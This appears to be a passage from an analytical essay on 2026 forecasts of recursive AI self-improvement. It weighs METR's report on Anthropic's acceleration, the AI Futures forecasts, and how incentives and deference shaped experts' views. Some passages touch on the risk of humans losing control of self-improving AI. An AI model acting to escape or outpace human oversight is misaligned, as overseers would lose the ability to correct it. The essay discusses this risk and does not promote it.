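| Present coding uplift | Doublings still needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (his rough lower bound, from METR's second trial) | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
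| 2 (his estimate) | 4.2 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic staff survey) | 2.7 | Autumn 2027 |

The doubling time is just as uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of two months. But the first figure came from heavy users of Claude Code and the second from a different survey, so some of the rise may be due to differences in who responded. Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

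All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. They tried to choose them before looking at the results, but acknowledged they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Lifland had seen the simple uplift method's result before he set his inputs.

From the August update on, the forecasters also all assumed that companies would go as fast as they technically could. Some forecasters had already been assuming this, even though their published notes implied that they were allowing for deliberate slowdowns. Small differences between earlier forecasts may therefore exist because the forecasters were answering different questions.

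### November's reversal

Less than three months later, METR's report arrived. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and named METR's report as the biggest single reason. They tried several ways of estimating the date:

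| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| The labour uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures for automated research tasks keep rising | Late 2027 |
| Each further point on the Epoch index keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |

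These five results are not independent, because they rely heavily on data from Anthropic. A problem with METR's reading or the staff surveys would affect several of them at once. The last one has a further weakness because it kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. Very few did, so its result comes from extreme runs of a model that had just failed. Also requiring a speedup of only 1.2 in May moved the predicted date later. The last one proposed several explanations for the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion.

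A large change of mind is reasonable after a surprise of this size, if the observation is right. Someone who had put 90% on a model that gave the observation a 4% chance, and 10% on a faster one that gave it a 40% chance, should now put about 53% on the faster model. If they also think there is a one-in-three chance that METR's estimate is wrong and uninformative, the figure is only about 38%. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders have to rely largely on trust when deciding how much to discount the estimate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who objected that the report "is missing too much".

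Some people who took METR's findings seriously changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that others were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thought that anyone who needed METR's findings to change their mind should have listened earlier to Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports of their own progress.

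The AI Futures forecasts moved in both directions, as you would expect from people who respond to evidence. The forecasters moved their dates later mostly because they fixed their model, and earlier mostly because AI did better than the model predicted. Since a wrong model can err either way, the moves to earlier dates are better evidence of how fast AI was improving.

### Forecasts that were too slow

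Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also underestimated the acceleration. According to thezvi, he expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

His forecast fits a private estimate, cited by Kokotajlo, that AI multiplied the labour going into AI research by 1.7. Under Cotra's assumptions, that much extra labour makes software improve 1.3 times as fast and overall progress 1.15 times as fast. By the same method, reaching METR's central estimates would take about 4.6 times as much labour. Greenblatt was right, however, if the true speedup is at the bottom of METR's range, where AI makes progress about 1.2 times as fast.

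Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes another underestimate. It raises its author's estimate of time horizons on large software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check from about four times as long as on METR's tasks to around 20 times. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, horizons seem to be a half to a third as long as on METR's. By these estimates, an agent's horizon can vary 40- to 60-fold depending on how easy the work is to check. A forecaster who assumed one horizon for all tasks could greatly underestimate progress on some and greatly overestimate it on others.

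Older forecasts based on computing power mostly look slow too. In 2020 Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and reached a median of 2050. Davidson's model gave about 2040 with his preferred settings. According to the AI Futures Project, both computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and the same model with updated data gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. The shift came from the new inputs, not from a change in the field's mood. But a few forecasts of this type were too fast. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010.

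Forecasts for 2025 alone show no general bias towards underestimating AI progress. In the AI 2025 survey, forecasters expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. However, AI companies earned about twice as much revenue as the respondents expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also found that forecasters had overestimated progress, though its author didn't think that forecasters as a group should change their views much.

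In 2025, AI benchmark results fell short of forecasts while sales exceeded them. This doesn't fit well with the common sceptical argument that AI does well on benchmarks but disappoints in use. The strong sales also fit Christiano's slow takeoff.

The main test of AI companies' own forecasts is still to come. Anthropic predicted that what it calls powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make that prediction precise enough to check and concludes that it is unlikely to come true.

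### Takeoff speed moved separately

Nearly all these dates are timelines, so changes in them don't show whether forecasters came to expect a faster takeoff. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about a year, while Lifland's was about two. They disagreed more about when takeoff would begin than about how long it would last.

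In August the project's timelines became slightly shorter, but a change to its model made the predicted takeoff slower. The model now included the time a company needs to train a new system before it can benefit from better software. This is close to Ord's point about generation times, and it made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, another author, gave a 25% chance that unknown sequential steps would make it take more than six months to get from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task.

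Some evidence pointed the other way. Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI acquires research taste after seeing a forthcoming test by P-Zero Research. In preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research tasks whose answers can be checked. Current models looked weaker on METR's judgement tasks, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the P-Zero result.

The project's model also links the two quantities. In December, 17% of its simulations had a feedback loop as strong as the one behind *AI 2027*, but the share was 35% among those that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. The same inputs that make AI helpful before full automation also make it helpful afterwards, so someone who accepts the model and shortens their timeline to 2027 should also expect a faster takeoff. Kokotajlo wasn't sure he agreed. He thought a later start might instead bring an extremely fast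 takeoff, because far more computing power would have accumulated by then.

The November forecast implies a fast takeoff but gives no figure for its length. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They did not expect a superhuman AI researcher until sometime in 2027, so they must have thought there was a good chance of getting from one to the other within months.

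### Opinion outside AI safety

Academic AI researchers gave much later dates. In a 2023 survey cited by the AI Futures Project, their median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task and 2116 for full automation of every human occupation. The 69-year gap is hard to defend, since a machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job. The question was whether machines could do the work, even if people still preferred human priests or nurses. The answers also changed a great deal depending on whether the survey gave a year and asked for the probability of reaching a milestone by then, or gave a probability and asked for the year.

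The AI Futures Project concluded that most experts had not thought much about the subject. The inconsistent answers support this conclusion, although it also favors the group's own view that timelines are much shorter. The inconsistency makes it hard to treat the survey as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Both medians are timelines, so they don't show how fast respondents expected takeoff to be.

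Forecasts on prediction sites fell between those of the academics and those of the AI Futures authors. In December 2025, combined forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, a similar site, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Metaculus's median forecast for AGI on 4 September 2026 was February 2033. The first figure combines several questions with different definitions of AGI, so the difference doesn't show that forecasters came to expect AGI later over those nine months. Both figures predate METR's report.

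For most of 2026, even people who model AI research closely regarded 2027 as an early date. In February, Thomas Kwa of METR published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model with eight parameters. It predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development around 2032.

After METR's report, some observers who had been sceptical of extreme risks partly changed their minds, according to Mother Jones. But the magazine found that the most alarmed people still came from a small, close-knit circle. Even within that circle, most thought the extreme risks were more likely a few years away than a few months.

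A forecaster's timeline may also depend on what they think benchmarks measure. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks than people who expected it later. But someone can expect rapid gains on every test and still have long timelines because they think the tests leave out most of what human work requires. Epoch AI cites how much the tests leave out as a major disagreement between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize. Scoring their benchmark forecasts wouldn't settle it.

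## Who changed their minds, when, and under what influences

Many of the people who expected an intelligence explosion in 2026 had worked at AI companies, and many of them knew one another. When METR reported in November that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, several of them moved their forecasts earlier, even though Anthropic had removed most of METR's best evidence from the public version. Anthropic's shares were due to start trading two weeks later. An outsider might well suspect that money and friendship did as much as evidence to revive belief in an intelligence explosion.

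### Money, friends and deference

In December 2024, the computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that insiders' views should probably get less weight than other people's. They wrote that people in the industry have "an incentive to say things that are in their commercial interests" and a record of doing so (quoted in Willison, 2024).

Narayanan and Kapoor gave the example of Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI needed to raise money, so while he was there he had a reason to talk up scaling, the idea that AI keeps improving as companies train bigger models. In 2024 he launched a start-up with much less money than its rivals, and he began to say that the gains from scaling had levelled off. The pair suggested, in a passage reproduced in jsr6720's *AI Hype machine*, that he now had to convince investors that a company with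 less capital could compete. TIME also noted that his new opinion was convenient for him.

But the evidence had changed along with Sutskever's interests. Within a few weeks, three news organisations reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models, so he had grounds for changing his mind even without a start-up to promote. His commercial interests explain both of his opinions equally well, so we can't use them to judge which one was right.

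Narayanan and colleagues' argument about scaling applies equally to the feedback loop. A company that is about to sell shares benefits if investors think its products will soon improve themselves. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, treats AGI as a mythology that companies helped revive in the 2010s. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published two days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, Salvaggio (2026) called the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom. He pointed to the redactions, METR's close ties to the industry and the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was seeking.

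Salvaggio also wrote that Anthropic had commissioned METR's report, which is only partly right. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. But METR takes no payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*. METR might still hesitate to anger a company whose data it needs, though it has criticised Anthropic before, concluding in May that the part of the company's risk report on AI research did not adequately support its conclusion.

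The personal ties are close too. Five of the eight people in the table below have worked at OpenAI: Paul Christiano, Daniel Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Of the other three, Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which has also funded Ryan Greenblatt's employer, Redwood Research. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Cotra now works at METR. She and Christiano are married, as the blogger Twyman mentions.

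People in this circle also rely on one another's judgement. In her essay on METR's report, Cotra thanked Greenblatt for help with the modelling, and Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland for comments. Kokotajlo and Lifland published much shorter timelines the same month. In August, Kokotajlo had chosen one input to his forecast partly by deferring to colleagues. Asking experts to read a draft is good practice, but it makes their later agreement less informative.

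Suppose fast and slow takeoff start out equally likely. Five forecasters each find independent evidence that is twice as likely if takeoff will be fast. Together, their evidence raises the odds of a fast takeoff to 32 to 1. If only one of them finds such evidence and the other four adopt her opinion, the odds should rise only to 2 to 1, even though five people have changed their minds in both cases.

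Claims can also become more confident as they spread. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus wrote that METR's 2025 technical report on time horizons was mostly responsible about its limits, but complained that METR's blog and social media posts left out the qualifications and that a "Twitter echo chamber" amplified the result. People soon predicted that within a year AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest tasks that take people over an hour. That now looks too optimistic, since OpenAI's agents still failed at most of the company's two- to four-hour research tasks in March 2026.

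### What eight people said, and when

Christiano's change of position matters most, because he was the leading advocate of slow takeoff. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (9 September 2026), he wrote that automated AI research could lead to a very rapid acceleration "very soon". He called the evidence very uncertain, but thought the feedback loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and limited computing power. He wrote that the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than all the years since 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That would be about 18 times the average pace since then.

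Some of the others had also written about takeoff earlier. In a 2020 essay, "Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds", Kokotajlo argued that the decisive moment could come before world economic growth speeds up. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), Amodei rejected the idea that powerful AI would transform the world within days, because experiments, physical processes and institutions take time. He still thought it could produce 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology in five to ten years.

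| Date | Person | Position at the time | Stated view | Evidence then public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Christiano | OpenAI staff | Slow: output doubles over four years before it doubles in one | Economic history and past technologies |
| 2020 | Cotra | Open Philanthropy | A date only: median of 2050 | Trends in computing power; estimates for the brain |
| December 2020 | Kokotajlo | Not at an AI company | The decisive moment may come before output speeds up | GPT-3, but nothing on how much AI helps research |
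| 2023 | Davidson | Open Philanthropy | About three years up to human level, then under a year to superintelligence | GPT-4; trends in chips and algorithms |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | Founder of an investment firm, formerly at OpenAI | A decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less | The same trends; Epoch AI's estimates of r |
| October 2024 | Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Very fast progress, but with physical and practical limits | Benchmark scores and scaling trends |
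| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project, formerly at OpenAI | About a year from superhuman coder to superintelligence | RE-Bench; METR's first time horizons |
| 2025 | Davidson | Forethought | About a 60% chance that full automation fits over three years of progress into one | Estimates of r; small surveys of researchers |
| Forecast for 2026 | Greenblatt | Redwood Research | AI speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 | Time horizons; METR's 2025 developer trial |
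| September 2026 | Christiano | Joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit | A rapid intelligence explosion may be close | OpenAI's forecast; company figures on AI-written code |
| September 2026 | Clark | Anthropic co-founder | Years of AI progress could take months | Estimates of r; company figures |
| September 2026 | Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | AI's help in building AI is already driving progress, which should slow down | Anthropic's automation index, published that month |
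| November 2026 | Cotra | METR | If acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year | METR's assessment, heavily redacted |

The source for Greenblatt's forecast is Mowshowitz. The other entries come from people's own writing or, for Amodei in 2026, from quotations in the press. Clark appears only once, as one of 22 co-authors on the September paper by Chan and colleagues, so the table can't show whether he changed his mind.

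Christiano changed his mind less than the contrast with 2018 suggests. He had always expected an explosion at the end of a slow takeoff, and in 2021 he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. He mainly came to expect the explosion sooner. By September 2026 he thought full automation of AI research could easily be anywhere from several months to several years away, and he did not mention the economy doubling first in his statement. That fits his warning to Yudkowsky in 2021 that the slow-takeoff prediction depended on longer timelines.

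People did not always change their jobs and their views together. Kokotajlo and Davidson kept broadly the same views of takeoff when they changed employers. Amodei's emphasis shifted while he stayed in the same job. Cotra and Christiano each changed roles and adopted a more urgent view, so we can't tell from their cases how much the job influenced them and how much the evidence did.

### Did belief move before the evidence?

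To some extent, people changed their minds before the evidence arrived, as you would expect if social pressure had revived belief in an intelligence explosion. Davidson published his model in 2023 and Aschenbrenner his essays in June 2024, well before anyone had measured AI's effect on the speed of AI research. When METR tested AI's effect on software developers in 2025, it found that AI slowed them down.

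An argument can be a good reason to change your mind even without new data. Davidson showed what followed from assumptions many people already accepted, and GPT-4 had made AI that could do research seem much closer. Economists had published the basic growth equation in 1995, so social influence may explain why people paid attention to his argument in 2023.

The people who changed their minds in November 2026 did so after seeing the evidence. METR's team and Greenblatt had both expected less acceleration than METR found. Cotra wrote that METR's findings pointed to much shorter timelines than most projections by outside researchers, including *AI 2027*. Their surprise suggests that the group was not merely confirming what its members already believed.

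People can also hold these views before they join an AI company. Kokotajlo wrote his 2020 essay before he joined OpenAI, and someone who thinks AI will soon transform the world has an obvious reason to work at a company building it. The large number of former OpenAI employees in the table therefore doesn't show that OpenAI changed their minds. Similarly, Aschenbrenner benefits financially if investors come to share his view, but he may have founded his firm because he already held it.

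### Did people without company ties move?

Some people outside the AI companies changed their minds. Yoshua Bengio, an academic, signed the September paper by Chan and colleagues, and Cotra was on METR's staff when she called its report the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. 80,000 Hours says the report changed the minds of some experts who had thought recursive self-improvement was further off. But many of them, including Cotra, belonged to the same small field of AI safety.

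Critics outside that field mostly kept their views. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI is best understood as a "normal" technology like electricity, which transformed the world but remained a tool. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected AI's effects to unfold over decades, because so many things have to go right before a better model usefully changes the economy.

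When Anthropic published its automation index in September 2026, Narayanan argued that handing tasks to AI is not the same as automating them, that automating tasks is not the same as automating the whole process, and that even automating the whole process would not necessarily speed up progress or start an intelligence explosion. He cited software engineering as a precedent, since AI now writes nearly all the code in many companies, but they still need engineers, products ship only moderately faster, and it's unclear whether users are better off. He expects people to remain necessary for the work between tasks, which is hard to specify. He also worries that researchers who all use similar models will converge on similar ideas, which could slow the field down even if each researcher becomes more productive.

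These points argue well against inferring an intelligence explosion from the share of tasks that Claude leads, but less well against METR's findings, because METR also measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. To reject those findings, Narayanan would have to argue that the index exaggerates progress, that something other than AI caused the speedup, or that limits outside the company will soon become the main constraint on progress.

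In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra, Narayanan had already proposed one such limit: products such as self-driving cars have to fail in real conditions before developers can learn from the failures, which takes time and willing users. This is a serious limit on products but much less of one on AI research, which takes place mostly on computers and can generate its own failures.

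Ramez Naam didn't change his mind much either. In his September 2026 essay *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, he estimated that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That is far more pessimistic than the main comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, though close to what their method gives with more cautious assumptions about how much AI helps researchers. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published the essay, called himself agnostic.

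Salvaggio stayed sceptical partly because of an experiment with AI agents. Researchers gave the agents questions from not-yet-published papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design and run their own experiments, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they used feedback badly and didn't start again when an approach had clearly failed. Narayanan reports similar limits in his own group's research but gives them little weight, because they could soon disappear.

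There are also sceptics inside the companies. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, wrote in *Iron Makes Iron* (Hyperdimensional) that David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves, were among those who doubted METR's result. Such critics objected that the redactions made it less rigorous, or thought Anthropic's growth came from spending on computing power. The second objection could still hold for experiment compute, which METR's public statement didn't rule out as a cause.

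Ball objected to the alarm. He wants people to stay in control of AI development, but he worries that a broad fear of self-improvement will lead to rules against any use of AI to improve AI. He had taken automated research seriously for some time. In February, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, he called it probably the most important development in AI over the coming year and asked policymakers to avoid hysterics.

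Self-interest could explain these views too, since OpenAI and Google compete with Anthropic and neither would welcome broad rules against automated research. But working for an AI company explains very little if it can account for both belief in an imminent explosion and doubt about one. Whether people belong to the AI safety community seems to predict their reactions better than whether they work at a company.

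Independence from both groups does not guarantee being right. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic with no stake in the leading companies, told TIME around the end of 2024 that AI had finally "hit a wall". METR's time horizons then grew from under an hour to at least half a day by early 2026. Critics have reputations and readers too, so anyone who discounts forecasts because of the forecasters' interests should discount the critics' claims similarly.

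### Did anyone revise towards slower?

Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their minds after *AI 2027* made them famous. Their group's December 2025 model implied a slower takeoff than *AI 2027* had, and its August 2026 update implied a slower one still. A group that only wanted attention, or the approval of people who expected a fast takeoff, would have had little reason to publish either change.

However, these revisions came mostly from correcting the model, not from disappointing results. Two or three years of poor results would be a harder test of whether the group's members follow the evidence, but AI progress never stalled, so we don't yet know how they would respond.

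Some forecasters also worked in an environment that may have pushed them towards slower views. Commenting on an Astral Codex Ten essay about Cotra's 2020 forecast, one reader said he had once suspected that such estimates were too early, because people want to live to see AGI. He had come to think they were biased towards being too late, even if Cotra wasn't aware of it. Another reader had repeatedly found that adjusting forecasts for the forecasters' supposed motives was easy to justify but misleading. These are anonymous opinions, but they show how easily motives can be used to explain a bias in either direction.

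### Do the same forces predict both swings?

Employment at AI companies, shared funders and close friendships were all present both when opinion moved towards slow takeoff and when it moved back, so they can't by themselves explain why it changed. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so he was an employee of an AI company when he published his case for slow takeoff in 2018. Many people in his social circle then adopted his view.

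OpenAI's public statements also show that a company can expect powerful AI soon without favouring fast takeoff. In "Planning for AGI and beyond", published in February 2023, OpenAI paired short timelines with slow takeoff and called the combination the safest. Later that year, it published its first Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for assessing dangerous abilities. The framework warned, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, that an AI able to improve itself might gain abilities faster than people could react. OpenAI was the same business with the same need for investors when it published both.

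Its commercial interests didn't clearly favour either view. A company can argue that slow takeoff gives society time to adapt, which justifies building powerful AI now and releasing successive versions. The prospect of fast takeoff gives investors a reason to back the leader before it pulls away, but it also gives governments a reason to step in. A company can therefore benefit from emphasising either prospect, depending on its audience.

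Commercial motives could explain the return of fast-takeoff views only if those motives had changed, and they may have. AI companies became far more valuable between 2023 and 2026, more of their staff held valuable shares, and by November Anthropic was about to go public. This could help explain why company leaders talked more about self-improvement in 2026. It does less to explain Davidson's work in 2023, which he did for a charitable grant-maker, or Kokotajlo's behaviour. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, even though he expected to lose his equity as a result.

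Deference can account for the size of both swings. If people in a small field copy the members they respect most, a few changes of mind can move everyone else in either direction. Christiano's essay could have started one swing this way, and Davidson's report the other. But deference doesn't explain why Christiano or Davidson reached their own conclusions. Explaining that requires looking at their arguments and evidence.

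### More informed and more biased

Company employees have a reason to exaggerate, but they also know things that nobody else knows. In December 2024, Narayanan and colleagues dismissed the second point. A reader of their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, quoted their claim that "there is just as much AI expertise in academia as in industry" and asked what it was based on. Even if the claim is true, inside information matters more than expertise for judging takeoff. An academic may understand machine learning as well as anyone at Anthropic and still know nothing about its unreleased models or how its researchers use them.

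Bias makes an insider's claim weaker evidence. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that AI is greatly speeding up a company's research. If it is, there is a 90% chance that an employee will tell you so. If it isn't, an honest but fallible employee will still say so 30% of the time. Hearing the claim should raise your estimate to 43%. But if shares and enthusiasm raise the rate of false claims to 80%, your estimate should rise only to 22%.

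Outsiders hear the claim but don't know how often such claims are false. They could estimate this by comparing what insiders say with the underlying data, but Anthropic has redacted the most important evidence. If McCandlish is right that publishing it would help other companies go faster, the strongest evidence for acceleration will usually be what a company most wants to hide. But with the evidence redacted, someone who suspects it is weak can't be proved wrong either.

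METR's assessment was meant to get around this problem, and it partly succeeded. METR saw benchmark scores, staff numbers, computing budgets and records of the company's spending on running AI agents. But Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the roughly 15 interviews excluded some topics. Two Anthropic researchers supplied much of the data, analysis and feedback. METR believed they understood the acceleration better than anyone else at the company, but if they shared a mistaken assumption, METR could easily have picked it up from them.

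METR could at least tell the public which of its findings depended on redacted material. Readers can then see where they have to rely on METR's judgement, but they can't tell whether that judgement was right.

Mowshowitz thought people should have believed the companies' warnings before METR confirmed them. He's right that the warnings were some evidence. But people who were exaggerating would have given the same warnings, so it was reasonable to wait for someone without shares in the companies to check.

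METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, which counts against the idea that the company simply hypes its progress. Anthropic could still have had a commercial motive for understating it, since crossing the company's own threshold would bring costly new duties. Its later statement to investors that it might "imminently" reach the threshold could attract buyers, but companies also disclose such things because investors can sue if they aren't told about a known risk.

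The most detailed public data and the most dramatic claims come from different companies. In November, Naam based his case mainly on figures from OpenAI and Google because, he said, Anthropic had not released data of the same detail and quality. He accused nobody of dishonesty, and described METR and the *AI 2027* forecasters as honest, mission-driven people who had done their best before real-world data existed.

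If Anthropic releases the three models that were still internal when METR finished its work, outsiders can test them and check whether the trend was as steep as METR reported. They still won't be able to check how much of it AI caused. Mowshowitz proposed that Congress ask to see the full report and subpoena the company if necessary, which would let people who neither work for Anthropic nor depend on it for access see the evidence.

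### When insiders ask for a slowdown

One objection to the commercial explanation is that many insiders are asking for slower AI progress. In September 2026, while METR was still working inside Anthropic, Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and, according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI*, accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". The day after Coxon resigned, Christiano wrote as he joined OpenAI's board that the industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

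A company that only wanted to sell shares would have little reason to warn the public that its product might escape human control, but such a warning also implies that the product is powerful. A coordinated slowdown would suit companies that are already ahead, because rivals would find it harder to catch up, and complicated rules cost small companies proportionally more than large ones. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, opposed it. Each company's position fit its commercial interests, though the AI companies may also have agreed with Amodei because they had seen similar evidence.

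Critics also ask why people who believe these warnings stay in the industry. Wilkins (2026), writing for Futurism, argued that Christiano undermined his warnings by remaining on OpenAI's board. Christiano answers that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion, and that he can help with safety oversight. His answer is consistent, but almost anyone who wanted to keep a position of influence could give it. Whether he is sincere has little bearing on whether he is right about the feedback loop.

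People's sacrifices are a better guide to their sincerity than their statements. Coxon gave up his job. Narayanan quotes OpenAI's recent promise not to pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely, but that is a much smaller sacrifice because, by OpenAI's own account, nobody is doing it yet. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, Amodei later published a second essay with five proposals for AI legislation and a list of steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. The proposals would require a significant sacrifice only if they became law.

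Christiano asked the world to judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, Anthropic's record in the autumn of 2026 was mixed. The company gave METR access to its data and let METR publish an unwelcome conclusion about its August risk report. But METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before during the weeks when its chief executive was asking everyone to slow down.
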